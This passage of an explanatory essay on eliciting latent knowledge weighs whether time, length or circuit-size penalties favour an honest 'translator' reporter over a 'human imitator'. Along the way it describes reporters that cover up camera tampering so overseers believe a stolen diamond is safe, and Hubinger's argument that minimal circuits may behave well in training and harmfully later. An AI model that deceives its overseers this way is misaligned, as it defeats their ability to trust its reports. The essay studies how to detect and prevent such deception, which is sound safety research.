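The imitator has to run its model of human reasoning to answer even a single question, whereas the translator can look up something the predictor has already computed. In the software flaws example, the imitator may have to check all 100 flaws, while the translator might need to read only one variable. If the tampering uses three flaws together, the imitator has 161,700 combinations to check.

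This advantage could grow as predictors improve. A better predictor infers more about the scene, and the translator can reuse those results, while the imitator has to do more reasoning of its own.

The argument depends on training questions that are hard to answer from the footage but easy to answer from the predictor's variables, and someone has to know the true answers. If a fairly quick imitator can answer all the training questions, harder problems never affect its score. Some problems are too hard for both reporters. If the footage shows an encrypted message, for instance, the predictor may be no more able to decode it than the imitator.

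Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that such a dataset exists, and they were much more hopeful about this idea than about their earlier ones. They would also accept a partial success in which the best reporter used translation as one step among other tricks, because designers might be able to extract that step and discard the rest.

The penalty could also count the time the predictor takes to compute the variables that the reporter reads. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts up a fake screen, which rips an hour later. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft, but the imitator has to wait for the rest of the predicted footage, because the rip will change what a viewer believes.

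But an AI system can sometimes work out what people will believe before it works out what is true. Suppose a robber first doctors the camera perfectly, and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is doctored, viewers will clearly go on believing the diamond is safe, even if it isn't yet clear whether the robber will take it. A reporter that saves time by answering at that point will report that the diamond is there.

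Comparing the reporter's answers across many scenarios also makes imitation harder. If two scenarios are almost identical but a viewer could spot the tampering in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that one looks suspicious. To pass such checks, an imitator has to keep its false answers consistent, which takes extra computation. Christiano and colleagues think this makes a time penalty more promising, but they also describe how an imitator might cheat by using a model only twice as large as a person's to find the errors in human beliefs and cover them up. If the predictor is a trillion times as large as a person's model, cheating could still be faster than translating.

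### How many bits is a step worth?

Hubinger is more sceptical. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, he argues that the translator might be so much longer than the imitator that its speed doesn't make up for the difference. A heavy enough penalty on time alone favours a lookup table of the training answers, so the penalty has to count length as well. The result then depends on how many bits it adds for each step.

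Suppose the imitator is one million bits long and takes ten billion steps per question. The translator is three million bits long but takes only ten million steps. A lookup table of the training answers is 100 million bits long and takes 1,000 steps. The table below shows each reporter's length plus the penalty for its average time per question.

| Charge for time | Imitator (bits) | Translator (bits) | Lookup table (bits) | Winner |
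|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 million | 3 million | 100 million | Imitator |
| Logarithm of steps | 1,000,033 | 3,000,023 | 100,000,010 | Imitator |
| 1 bit per 100,000 steps | 1.1 million | 3.0 million | 100 million | Imitator |
| 1 bit per 1,000 steps | 11 million | 3.01 million | 100 million | Translator |
| 20 bits per step | 200 billion | 203 million | 100 million | Lookup table |

The translator is 1,000 times as fast as the imitator, but under Levin complexity this saves only ten bits. A logarithmic penalty therefore barely helps here unless the two reporters are nearly the same length. With a penalty per step, the translator scores better if the penalty is between about one bit per 5,000 steps and nearly ten bits per step.

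The translator also has to score better than every other possible reporter, which could narrow that seemingly wide range. Hubinger considers this requirement the main weakness of the argument. Suppose a faster imitator stores some common conclusions in advance, so it is 1.2 million bits long and takes 50 million steps. The translator then scores better only if the penalty is above about one bit per 22 steps. A designer who doesn't know the lengths and speeds of all these reporters can't tell whether a given penalty is in the right range.

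The imitator may also be shorter than it first seems. A predictor that forecasts what people will do already contains a model of people, and Christiano and colleagues expect that a reporter could reuse it. The imitator would then need much less code of its own, though it would still need time to run the model on the footage.

Hubinger thinks the best way to avoid choosing how heavily to penalise time is to penalise circuit size, which counts length and time together. But he knows of no reason why the resulting balance should favour the translator. In the example, if each step takes one gate, the translator needs about ten million gates and the imitator ten billion. If the lookup table needs 100 million gates, the penalty favours the translator. But if each step takes more than about ten gates, the penalty favours the table.

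### Translating from unfamiliar variables

The translator may not be faster than the imitator. Hubinger points out that the translator's computing time grows with the size of the predictor's model, while the imitator's grows with the size of a person's. A very capable predictor could have a far larger model than any person. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a predictor with 10^13 variables, where answering almost any question could mean looking at many of them. If the predictor in the numerical example grew until translation took 1,000 times as long, the translator would take ten billion steps, the same as the imitator. The translator would then be a longer program and no faster, so no time penalty could favour it.

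Christiano and colleagues work through a version of this problem in the Game of Life. In their example, the predictor tracks every cell, while people see only how many cells are filled in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. The people think in terms of a few kinds of object, such as one with five cells that moves diagonally.

The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object and search the board for it, while the imitator needs only the rules for how objects behave. If an object has a million cells, the translator may have to store and check all million, but the rule "moves diagonally at speed 1" is no longer than it would be for a small object. For large enough objects, the imitator is therefore both shorter and faster.

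The required size of the objects depends on how hard the imitator's reasoning is. The imitator has to find which histories of objects could have produced the counts people see. With ten objects and 100 possible histories for each, there are 10^20 combinations. An imitator that checked them all would be far slower than a translator looking for patterns of a million cells. But a cleverer imitator could skip most of the combinations, so the example doesn't show whether the imitator or the translator is faster in practice.

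These arguments suggest that, in general, the translator's speed advantage is smaller when the predictor's variables are further from human ones, although nobody has proved this. Suppose someone asks how many gliders are on a board of a million cells, and the imitator needs a billion steps to answer.

- If the predictor keeps a list of gliders, the translator can count them in perhaps 100 steps, which makes it ten million times as fast as the imitator.
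- If the predictor tracks cells, the translator can check every position for the 16 forms of a glider. This takes about 16 million steps, so it is only about 60 times as fast.
- If the predictor's variables correspond to neither cells nor gliders, the translator may have to reconstruct the board first, and might be slower than the imitator.

Variables at a higher level than ours cause a different problem. A predictor that forecasts elections without modelling individual voters never computes what a particular voter wants. The translator would have no earlier results to reuse, so it would have to compute this from scratch.

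By this reasoning, a time penalty on the reporter works best when the predictor already uses concepts close to ours, which is when people need the least help. A time limit on the predictor might be more useful if it made the predictor track gliders instead of cells, because translation would be shorter and faster. But if the limit made the predictor use efficient variables that people don't recognise, translation could become harder.

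### Fast searches don't find the fastest programs

A time penalty may also fail to carry over to programs that the system finds for itself, which is known as the delegation problem. Searching for the fastest program takes time, so a system under time pressure will usually accept one that is easy to find, even if a faster one exists.

Suppose a task can be done by a 20-bit program that takes 10,000 steps or a 40-bit program that takes 100 steps. If each step adds one bit to the total, the longer program has the lower total, 140 bits against 10,020. But universal search takes roughly 2^20 × 10,000 steps, or ten billion, to find the shorter program, and about 2^40 × 100, or 100 trillion, to find the longer one. If the search steps count too, a system does better to stop searching once it finds the shorter program, unless it will run the result billions of times.

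Universal search first reaches the program with the lowest Levin complexity, so even a steep penalty per step on the whole system can become a mild, logarithmic penalty on the programs the search finds. In the example of the three reporters, a logarithmic penalty favoured the imitator.

Hubinger set out the problem in 2019 in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, which asks whether the smallest circuit that does a task could behave well in training and cause harm later. The hope was that such a circuit would need extra gates to check whether training was over, so it couldn't be the smallest. His argument against this has three steps:

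1. Suppose the smallest circuit for some varied set of tasks works by searching for a good strategy and then following it.
2. Suppose that on one of these tasks, the search finds a harmful strategy.
3. Combine all the tasks into a single large one. The same circuit is the smallest for the combined task, and it still behaves harmfully in some cases.

One reader observes that the proof would work for any property, not just harmfulness. It therefore applies to reporters too. If the fastest reporter searches for ways to answer, and the search sometimes finds an imitator, penalising the reporter's size doesn't rule out imitation.

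Another reader doubts that the smallest circuit would search at all. People search when they don't know a solution, but a circuit with the solution built in would be faster. Hubinger replies that storing a solution for every task takes more gates as the number of tasks grows, while a single learning procedure can handle them all. The argument is therefore stronger for a system facing a huge variety of problems than for a reporter answering questions about one vault.

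Christiano gives an example in which delegation makes a system give more weight to speed. Suppose the shortest program for some task is 1,000 bits long, but a local search, which makes small improvements to a draft, can find it in 2^500 steps. Including the program directly adds 1,000 bits to the penalty. Under a logarithmic time penalty, running the search adds only about 500 bits, plus a little for its code, so the prior favours the search.

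In this search, adding two bits to a program doubles the time needed to find it, as does doubling the program's running time. A doubling of running time therefore counts as much as two bits of length, compared with one bit under Levin complexity. Christiano concludes that the best available search algorithm determines how strongly a system favours speed. His example is compatible with Hubinger's argument. Delegation can strengthen a logarithmic time penalty and weaken a steep one, because in both cases the search determines how running time trades off against program length.

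The predictor can delegate too. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that identifies the objects in a scene and then trains a small model to simulate them quickly. Some of what the system knows is then inside this small model, so the reporter has to learn to read each new scene's model. If the reporter searches for any method that gives answers people would accept, it could end up with an imitator. Penalising the reporter's total time may not prevent this, because the search takes far more computation than producing the final answer.

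As a remedy, they suggest asking the system for evidence that its answer came from the fastest method that works on the training questions. They also suggest training the reporter to point out the inner model, so that people can apply the same precautions to it. They regard both ideas as preliminary.

### Proposals since 2022

Later work has tried to give the translator a further advantage and to make time penalties carry over to inner searches. A proposal from March 2022 builds on an observation by Christiano and colleagues that a translator works with only one predictor, while an imitator works with almost any predictor that forecasts the same footage. It gives a reporter credit for how much of the predictor's structure it depends on. The translator depends on all of it, but the imitator depends at most on the part that models people. The translator then wins if

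translator's size < imitator's size + size of the rest of the predictor.

Suppose the translator has three million gates and the imitator one million. The translator wins if the rest of the predictor has five million gates, but the imitator wins if it has only one million. The credit therefore helps most when the translator is small compared with the predictor. An imitator could be designed to earn the same credit by checking that the predictor matches a stored copy, but each gate it checks would add about as much to its penalty as the credit removes. A short, efficient test that recognises the whole predictor would still defeat the scheme, although such a test may not exist.

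In September 2022, another set of proposals addressed inner searches. One requires that the output of each gate go to only one other gate. Each part of the circuit then serves a single purpose, so if any part is larger than it has to be, the whole circuit is too. The penalty would therefore apply to every inner program, but the circuit couldn't reuse any result, so it would have to compute a number 1,000 times if 1,000 later calculations needed it.

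Another approach is to apply the time penalty only to the final program, not to the search that finds it. The system could then work out the answer during the unpenalised search and produce a program that only prints it. To prevent this, the search must run without access to the exact question but with enough information to find a suitable program. The proposal doesn't specify how to do both.

This work is all theoretical, and none of the proposals included an experiment that trained reporters under different time penalties. Parts of the idea would be simple to try, such as Christiano and colleagues' suggestion to attach a reporter to every layer of a predictor and prefer those that read the earlier layers.

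They also suggest training many reporters with different time penalties and rejecting any plan if at least one reports tampering. This would make the exact penalty per step matter less, because only one reporter would have to be a translator. But a reporter that had memorised its training answers might raise false alarms on new questions. The owner could identify such reporters by testing them on easy questions left out of the training data. Imitators would pass that test, but they would do no harm as long as the group included at least one translator.
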